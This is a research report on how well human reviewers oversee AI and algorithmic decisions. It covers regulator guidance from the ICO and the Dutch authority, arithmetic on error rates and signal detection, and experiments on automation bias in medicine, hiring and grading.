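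The ICO describes a pattern but does not say what percentage of employers got this wrong. It also does not compare the rejected applicants with the successful ones, so we cannot tell whether the software turned away good candidates. Some employers do not claim to review rejections at all. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

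When the ICO published these findings, it was also consulting on draft guidance on the new provisions. In short, the ICO's test is whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

### Which signs measure quality

The British and Dutch regulators look for much the same things when they assess a review process. Most of these show whether a reviewer had a fair chance of catching an error, but only a couple show whether the reviewer caught any.

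| Sign | What a regulator can check | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Whether reviewers can overrule the software without suffering for it | Procedure |
| Competence | Qualifications, training and understanding of the software | Procedure, unless someone tests the reviewers |
| Time | Caseloads and daily targets | Procedure |
| Information | Whether reviewers see the relevant facts, including facts the software lacks | Procedure |
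| Override log | How often reviewers depart from the software, and why | Activity |
| Checked samples | How many decisions in a sample are wrong, against a set limit | Quality, if the reference standard is sound |
| Planted errors | Whether reviewers spot false data or outputs | Catch rate for errors of that kind |

The procedural signs are worth checking because their absence can make a good review impossible. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late. A reviewer who can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment will dismiss the flag at once, but the clock data alone gives no basis for judging it. In another example, a manager notices that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but cannot use their formal authority to correct it because they have never learned how to change anything in the system. The paper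 sets no minimum time per case, since a suitable time depends on the decision.

The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), presents the guidance as practical help for organisations, structured around people, technology and design, process, and governance. The guidance leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when one affects someone "significantly".

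The ICO expects organisations to record each override and the reasons for it. This is useful if someone then checks whether the overrides were right, but otherwise the log gives only an override rate. Logging can also discourage overrides, as it helped to do among Polish employment advisers, who were already deterred by their workload and a lack of guidance. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and that staff would have to explain themselves. The Dutch paper reports that the advisers rarely went against the algorithm, partly out of fear of punishment.

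Both regulators also suggest planting errors, which they call mystery shopping. This comes much closer to measuring quality. But a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so somebody also has to check the outputs that reviewers changed. The ICO allows for this in its toolkit, where it expects a process for reviewing decisions again, for instance where there is "one rogue human reviewer".

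### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green doubts that better-written rules of this kind would solve the problem. He collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined meaningful oversight precisely, and Green found that policies calling for human oversight rarely cited evidence that it works.

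Green argues that most of the evidence suggests otherwise. In the research he reviews, people struggle to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, accept bad recommendations, and often make matters worse when they override. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Oversight is also structurally difficult because agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence, including a study in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

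Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a poor system look acceptable, so that nobody asks whether an agency should be using it at all. This objection would hold even if reviewers did better. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any.

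Oversight can also shift blame onto the people overseeing the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but thinks the people who chose to deploy the system bear more responsibility. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but here a rule requiring human oversight helps to put the person there.

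Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor. A trustworthy algorithm can do most of the decision-making when little discretion is needed. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should be used only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

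If people and software will work together, Green wants the agency to test them together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The agency would publish its report, which an elected body or a public process would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the council approves it.

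Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, take a more favourable view of oversight. They accept that reviewers may rely too much on software, or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it, but still think the extra safeguard seems preferable from a regulatory point of view. They do not support this judgement with measured error rates. They also note that the AI Act addresses some of the objections, for instance by requiring investment in AI literacy, a duty that the EU has since softened.

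Their other arguments depend less on accuracy. Software cannot be held liable, so having a human overseer means that someone can be held legally responsible. A person can also respond to circumstances. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after learning that a pupil with poor marks is caring for siblings. Green agrees that such decisions need discretion, but he doubts that people exercise it well when they have an algorithm's advice, because they tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. He would also ask whether the person held responsible had any say in choosing the system. Corrêa and her colleagues share part of this concern. They fault the AI Act for lacking rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole.

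Regulators have moved closer to Green's position. He found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment, but the Dutch consultation paper now calls such a test advisable. It also advises asking how long reviewers need and what information they lack. The ICO expects organisations to sample decisions and set limits on error rates, though it lists planted errors only as an option. An organisation can still assign a trained, authorised reviewer with a manageable caseload and never find out whether that person improves the decisions.

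## When a reviewer lowers the error rate and when a reviewer raises it

Whether a reviewer improves a system's output depends on three numbers: the machine's error rate *p*, the reviewer's catch rate *d* and the reviewer's false-correction rate *f*. The errors left after review come from two sources. The reviewer misses some of the machine's errors, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*), and spoils some outputs that were right, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. So:

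error rate after review = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Review helps if the result is smaller than *p*. That happens when the reviewer removes more errors than they add, or *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*, which rearranges to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *f* / *d*

Suppose a translator reviews letters translated by software, correcting 60% of the wrong ones and introducing errors into 3% of the right ones. (All numbers here that don't come from a named study are illustrative.) If the software gets 100 of 1,000 letters wrong, the translator corrects 60 of them, misses 40 and spoils 27 of the 900 good ones. That leaves 67 wrong letters, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.7%.

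Then the supplier improves the software, and only 20 letters in 1,000 are wrong. The same translator repairs 12, misses 8 and spoils about 29 of the 980 good ones. Review therefore leaves about 37 letters wrong and raises the error rate from 2% to 3.7%. The translator is as careful as before, but has fewer errors to repair and more good letters to spoil. Review breaks even when the software's error rate, *p*, is about 4.8%, where *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 0.03/0.6. Even if the software were perfect, this translator would leave 3% of the letters wrong.

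### What happens when people use their discretion

Real reviewers can be far from break-even. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict rejected 43.8% of its wrong advice, but also about 32% of its correct advice. They were right 61.8% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all of its advice. At those rejection rates, their review would have helped only if the AI had been wrong in more than about 42% of cases.

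Across the whole experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that when a machine is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

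A reviewer who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one. On other questions, the reviewer must also find a better answer, and may have little time left to do it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time alone and uses a decision aid that is right 70% of the time. After considering and rejecting the aid's advice, the person has less time left and is right only 40% of the time. If they accept half the advice regardless of its quality, they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either the person or the aid alone. If they accept 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, they are right 66% of the time, which is better than the person alone but still worse than always accepting the advice.

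*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports a more hopeful result from a simulation based on data about how far people rely on AI. The simulated clinicians relied more on the AI when it was more accurate, yet their predicted error rates kept falling. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, predicted error rates were between 5% and 9%, so review helped at every level of experience and difficulty. The simulation did not test a more accurate AI than that. The translator in the example also helps at 10%, and raises the error rate only when the AI is more accurate.

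### When one kind of error costs more

So far, every wrong output has counted the same. If a missed error does harm *M* and a false correction does harm *F*, review reduces the total harm when *pdM* > (1 − *p*)*fF*. For the translator working with the improved software, this holds if a missed error is more than about two and a half times as harmful as a false correction. A hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to find one more tumour, so a reviewer who raises the number of errors can still be worth having. The reduction in harm must also be large enough to justify the reviewer's time.

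Review can also do harm while lowering the error rate. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that misreading a letter in a paragraph of text is a much smaller error than turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. A reviewer who fixes forty spelling mistakes but misplaces one decimal point has lowered the error rate but may have cost the company a lot of money. Lonkar therefore sets separate limits for critical errors, so that a good average cannot hide them.

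### Why the two rates move together

The translator's 60% and 3% can change, and signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, explains how. Each output gives the reviewer an impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and the reviewer steps in when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some right outputs seem more suspect than some wrong ones. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer's impressions separate wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias*, or the criterion, is where the reviewer sets the threshold.

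In the standard version, impressions of right and wrong outputs follow two normal curves of equal width, with their averages *s* units apart. If the threshold lies *k* units above the average for right outputs, then:

*d* = Φ(*s* − *k*) and *f* = Φ(−*k*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The translator's rates correspond to *s* = 2.13 and *k* = 1.88. In the table, the sensitivity stays the same and only the threshold changes.

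| Threshold for stepping in | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Errors left if the machine is wrong 10% of the time | Errors left if it is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight doubt | 80% | 10% | 11.0% | 10.2% |
| The translator's usual threshold | 60% | 3% | 6.7% | 3.7% |
| Strong doubt | 42% | 1% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Near certainty | 23% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 1.7% |

The most suspicious reviewer catches the most errors, but also changes so many correct judgements that the final output contains the most errors. The last row also qualifies the earlier result, because it shows that a reviewer can still improve on very good software by intervening only when nearly certain. The improvement is small, though, and more than three-quarters of the software's errors remain.

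Telling reviewers to be more suspicious changes their threshold for making corrections, while showing them the German source text raises their sensitivity to errors. An employee who can't read the source has a sensitivity of zero, so their catch rate equals their false-correction rate wherever they set the threshold. On a yes-or-no question, they therefore lower the error rate only if the machine is wrong more than half the time.

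*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight and extends it from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. To detect unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell a correct detection from a false alarm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also treats monitoring as signal detection and lists three requirements: signs of an error must be available, and the reviewer must notice them and interpret them correctly.

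More information doesn't necessarily raise sensitivity. Some of the car-price participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications, each with an explanation. They rejected correct advice less often than people who saw only the overall verdict (about 23% instead of 32%), but they also rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). Their accuracy rose to 66.9%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these participants had become more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

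### People miss more of what is rare

Thresholds also shift when errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

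People miss very rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

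*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data, so the true average shift may be smaller, though its direction is hard to doubt.

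This shift is partly sensible if both kinds of error are equally harmful, since the table shows that a reviewer should demand more evidence when the machine is better. The shift does damage when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with weapons and tumours. People may also stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to this.

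*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but fall further short of the reliance it warrants. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened their idea of the target as real examples became scarce. Few reviewers in offices get such feedback, so a translator who rarely meets a real mistake might start treating clumsy phrases as mistakes, which would raise the false-correction rate. This is an extrapolation from laboratory tasks, and checking a translation is a different kind of work from looking for a shape.

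Raising the catch rate without raising false alarms has proved difficult. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one remedy, short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback, helped people find more rare targets, but it also increased false alarms.

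Because of the prevalence effect, an agency that plants errors in one letter in five may measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve when real errors turn up in one letter in fifty. For the same reason, a catch rate from an experiment on translators applies best to software that is wrong about as often as the software in the experiment.

### A separate judgement and an arbiter

Instead of checking the machine's answer, a person can judge the case without seeing it, and a third person can settle any disagreement. Many breast-screening programmes use a similar arrangement with two human readers. Suppose the question is yes or no, the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and the human and the arbiter are each wrong 15% of the time. If all their errors are independent:

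- The machine and the human are both wrong in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases. They agree, so nobody asks the arbiter.
- They disagree in 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22% of cases, and the arbiter gets 15% of those wrong, which adds 3.3%.

The final error rate is 4.8%, less than half the machine's, even though each person is less accurate than the machine. The catch rate is 72% (0.85 × 0.85, because both people must be right), and the false-correction rate is 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15, because both must be wrong).

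This depends heavily on the human's errors being independent of the machine's. Suppose the human is still wrong 15% of the time overall, but is wrong in half the cases that the machine gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 5% of cases, and the final error rate rises to about 7.3%. If the human is wrong in every case where the machine is wrong, the final rate is about 10.8%, worse than the machine alone. As the errors become more correlated, disagreements fall from 22% of cases to 5%, so the arbiter has less to do, and an organisation that looked only at the number of disagreements might think the process was working well.

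Showing people the machine's answer first can easily create correlated errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

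Reviewers who work separately can still make the same errors, because some cases are hard for everyone. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe showed people the same displays twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if people always miss the same targets. Misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clearly visible, but were a mixture of random and repeated misses when the letters were faint and the background was noisy. On one type of display in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. The second look came from the same person, but these results suggest that a second reviewer protects better against lapses of attention than against errors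 on difficult cases.

Software that checks software faces the same difficulty. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight setups of one language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. On 191 of them, all eight chose the same label, but the human coders had chosen a different one. People can easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. In the car-price experiment, the same model gave separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications, and the AI's advice was no more accurate when the two verdicts agreed. But participants rejected only 25% of the wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't.

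*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls correlated human and machine failures the most dangerous kind. It recommends measuring how often the person and the machine fail together, which can't be determined from separate accuracy figures for each.

### Referring only the doubtful cases

Referring only some cases to a person can work better than having them review every case, because errors can be more common among the referred cases. Suppose the software translates 1,000 letters with 100 errors and refers the 200 translations it is least sure about. If 80 of the errors are among them, the error rate in the referred letters is 40%, far above the translator's break-even rate of 4.8%. The translator repairs 48 letters and spoils about 4, leaving about 56 of the 1,000 wrong, compared with 67 when the translator reviewed them all. Only 2.5% of the other 800 letters are wrong, so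 the translator would have spoiled more of those than they repaired.

If the software's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the pile will contain about 20 errors, and referral will barely help. If the software is most confident when it is wrong, the pile might contain only 5. The translator would then correct 3 letters and introduce errors into about 6, so review would make the output worse.

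The table compares the forms of review for a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. The first four rows use the same translator.

| Form of review | Cases a person examines | Overall catch rate | Overall false-correction rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing every output | 100% | 60% | 3% | 6.7% |
| Random sample, corrected before release | 5% | 3% | 0.15% | 9.8% |
| Referral, useful confidence scores | 20% | 48% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
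| Referral, uninformative scores | 20% | 12% | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| Separate judgement and arbiter, independent errors | 100%, and 22% again | 72% | 2.25% | 4.8% |
| The same, human wrong in half of the machine's errors | 100%, and 15% again | 42.5% | 1.7% | 7.3% |

The results in the referral rows depend on whether low confidence scores identify the answers most likely to be wrong, and these scores can be unreliable. Yorke considered a hypothetical rule that referred every answer scoring below 0.99. The share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% depending on how the model was set up, while accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. In the setup that referred 0.9%, reviewers would have seen at most about 3% of the labels that differed from the human coding. The scores were not calibrated, so a score of 0.99 did not mean a 99% chance of being right. In some setups, the scores were unrelated to the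 final answer.

Models of referral often assume that these problems don't exist. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes calibrated scores and perfectly accurate reviewers. With perfect reviewers, sending more cases to people can never raise the error rate, so the model cannot show when to stop referring cases.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, allows for fallible reviewers and includes kinds of error that the AI cannot detect. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing the flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 25. Better flagging couldn't close the whole gap, because the AI would still miss the kinds of error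 it cannot detect.

### When output outgrows reviewing time

A reviewer also needs enough time. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) sets the constraint that the number of outputs, *V*, multiplied by the time each one needs, *L*, must not exceed the available reviewing time, *C*. Beyond that point, the catch rate *d* falls, and the number of undetected errors, *Vp*(1 − *d*), grows faster than *V*.

Suppose the translator needs two minutes per letter and has 400 minutes a day, enough for 200 letters. If the software gets 10% of letters wrong, the translator catches 12 errors and misses 8. The agency then doubles its output to 400 letters. If the translator reads a random half properly, they still catch 12 errors, but 28 now get through. The agency's records look the same as before because they include only the errors caught.

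Spending one minute on every letter could be worse than reading only half of them. Reading half the letters halves both the catch rate and the false-correction rate, so the break-even error rate stays at 4.8%. If skimming halves the catch rate but leaves the false-correction rate at 3%, the break-even error rate rises to about 9%, and review removes hardly any errors overall.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

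If output grows 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double a fixed reviewing capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore recommends limiting how much material enters review, particularly where anyone can submit it, as with patent applications and court filings. Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so a manager can't use it to work out exactly where the overload begins. A translation agency, however, controls its own volume and can choose to release letters only as fast as its translators can read them.

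## Experiments in which people review a machine's recommendation

Experiments can measure the rates that the previous section assumed. Researchers give people cases with known answers, show them a machine's recommendation for each, and record their decisions. They can compare the results with those of people working alone and of the machine alone. The choice of comparison matters because reviewers can do better than unaided people but worse than the machine.

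### Pairs against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compares measures of accuracy, error and quality using Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). On average, people with AI performed 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

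In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose among fixed options. The pairs fell 0.27 short on these tasks but came out 0.19 ahead on creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks let a person supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

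Whether the people or the AI performed better alone made a larger difference. When the people were better, the human-AI pairs beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pairs scored 0.54 below the AI alone. This is a problem for oversight because, as Green pointed out, agencies usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, about the same as in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

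This shortfall is larger than the earlier 0.23, but it doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. The margins of error overlap, the experiments are almost entirely different, and excluding outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The update does show that generative AI has not eliminated the shortfall. AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably under-represents the newest models. It also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, and it calls for larger independent audits.

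### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned in the previous section. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

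The last column of the table combines the two published rates in proportion to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy. The inexperienced radiologists scored well below that because they corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but also replaced about 20% of the right ones with wrong answers. Automation bias explains only part of their result, since people who always deferred would not have changed any right suggestions. The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors and were about as accurate as the suggestions.

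Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so their figures don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the images unaided. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that made that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, in 20 brain scans, reading each scan with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group are too few to show that experience gives full protection, and wrong suggestions considerably affected even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram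 study.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided but 39% with the AI. The readers may have taken a missing mark to mean that the breast was healthy.

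Training doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. The same review reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's suggestions unchanged, while others received versions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The physicians given the altered versions reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

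*Augmentation or erosion?* covers another experiment, in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. Outside medicine, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that incorrect AI support swayed people's judgements of criminal defendants, to a degree that depended on when they received it.

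### Changing good advice

Reviewers who intervene often can make the output worse too. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. The researchers compared the predictions with each pupil's actual percentile rank.

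Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. The recommendation became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

People chose the algorithm in 66% of cases when they had to delegate the decision fully, and about 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust its result. Those who could adjust it also felt more confident in their answers, but their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who delegated. The difference is small, but the extra work did not improve accuracy. These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving whatever the algorithm produced.

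Participants also failed to focus their corrections on the worst recommendations. They changed 60% of recommendations that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller changes to the worse ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

That may be a little harsh on the participants, who saw only the facts that the model had used. Suppose a pupil whose profile suggests a middling score comes near the top. The model makes a large error, but the reviewer can't tell that from the profile. In signal detection terms, such reviewers have very little sensitivity to the model's errors, however hard they try. The participants also never learned how accurate their predictions were, so they couldn't discover that their changes weren't helping.

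Professionals can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, although the same shadow on a scan can mislead both the AI and the radiologist.

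*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar gap in a trial of GPT-4, an early language model. Fifty physicians worked through written medical cases, and expert raters scored their reasoning without knowing who had used the model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions or asked the model poor questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

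### Preferences and expectations about the machine

A reviewer may have preferences that affect every correction. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

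About a third of the professionals saw no AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even so, the professionals followed the two AIs to the same extent. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women, so human review did not correct the generic AI's bias.

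The professionals also tended to choose the kinds of applicant they had said before the task that they preferred. This tendency was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. So the recommendations shifted the average choice without making individual reviewers less partial.

Yet the professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendations. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

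The experiment also had two standards for a good decision, accuracy and fairness. In the researchers' tests, the generic models predicted applicants' performance with about 91% to 92% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair models. A professional who followed the generic AI could therefore make better predictions while discriminating more. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

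People's expectations about machines can affect how they correct errors even when they have no preference between applicants. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always three points off. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the pupil deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the pupil deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

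Teachers who left the score unchanged would have been three points from the fair mark. When the score was harsh, their final marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the score, and about 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was lenient, the gaps were about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, which is no clear difference.

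The label affected how far teachers corrected harsh scores, but under either label they left a good part of the error in place, even though the exercise came with a list showing which answers were right. Because finding the fair mark took little more than counting, the experiment isolates the effect of the label well. It provides weaker evidence about essays, where the fair mark is open to dispute.

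Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI scores stand when they saw the AI as competent and responsible. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because teachers rated competence after they had graded the exercise, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

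### Where review raised accuracy

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which one research team used the same design on different tasks and got opposite results. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

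On the bird images, people and the AI together did much better than either alone. The AI got 27 of 100 images wrong, so to reach 90% accuracy the participants must have corrected at least 17 of those errors (63%). On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

A short calculation helps explain the difference. If people's errors are independent of the AI's, then when only one of them is right, it is the person about 61% of the time on the bird images but only 31% of the time on the hotel reviews. Participants who disagreed with the AI about a hotel review should therefore usually have deferred to it.

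The bird participants reached 90% partly by recognising many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, since trusting themselves in every disagreement would have given them only the 81% they achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This fits the overall pattern in their data, though they did not test it directly.

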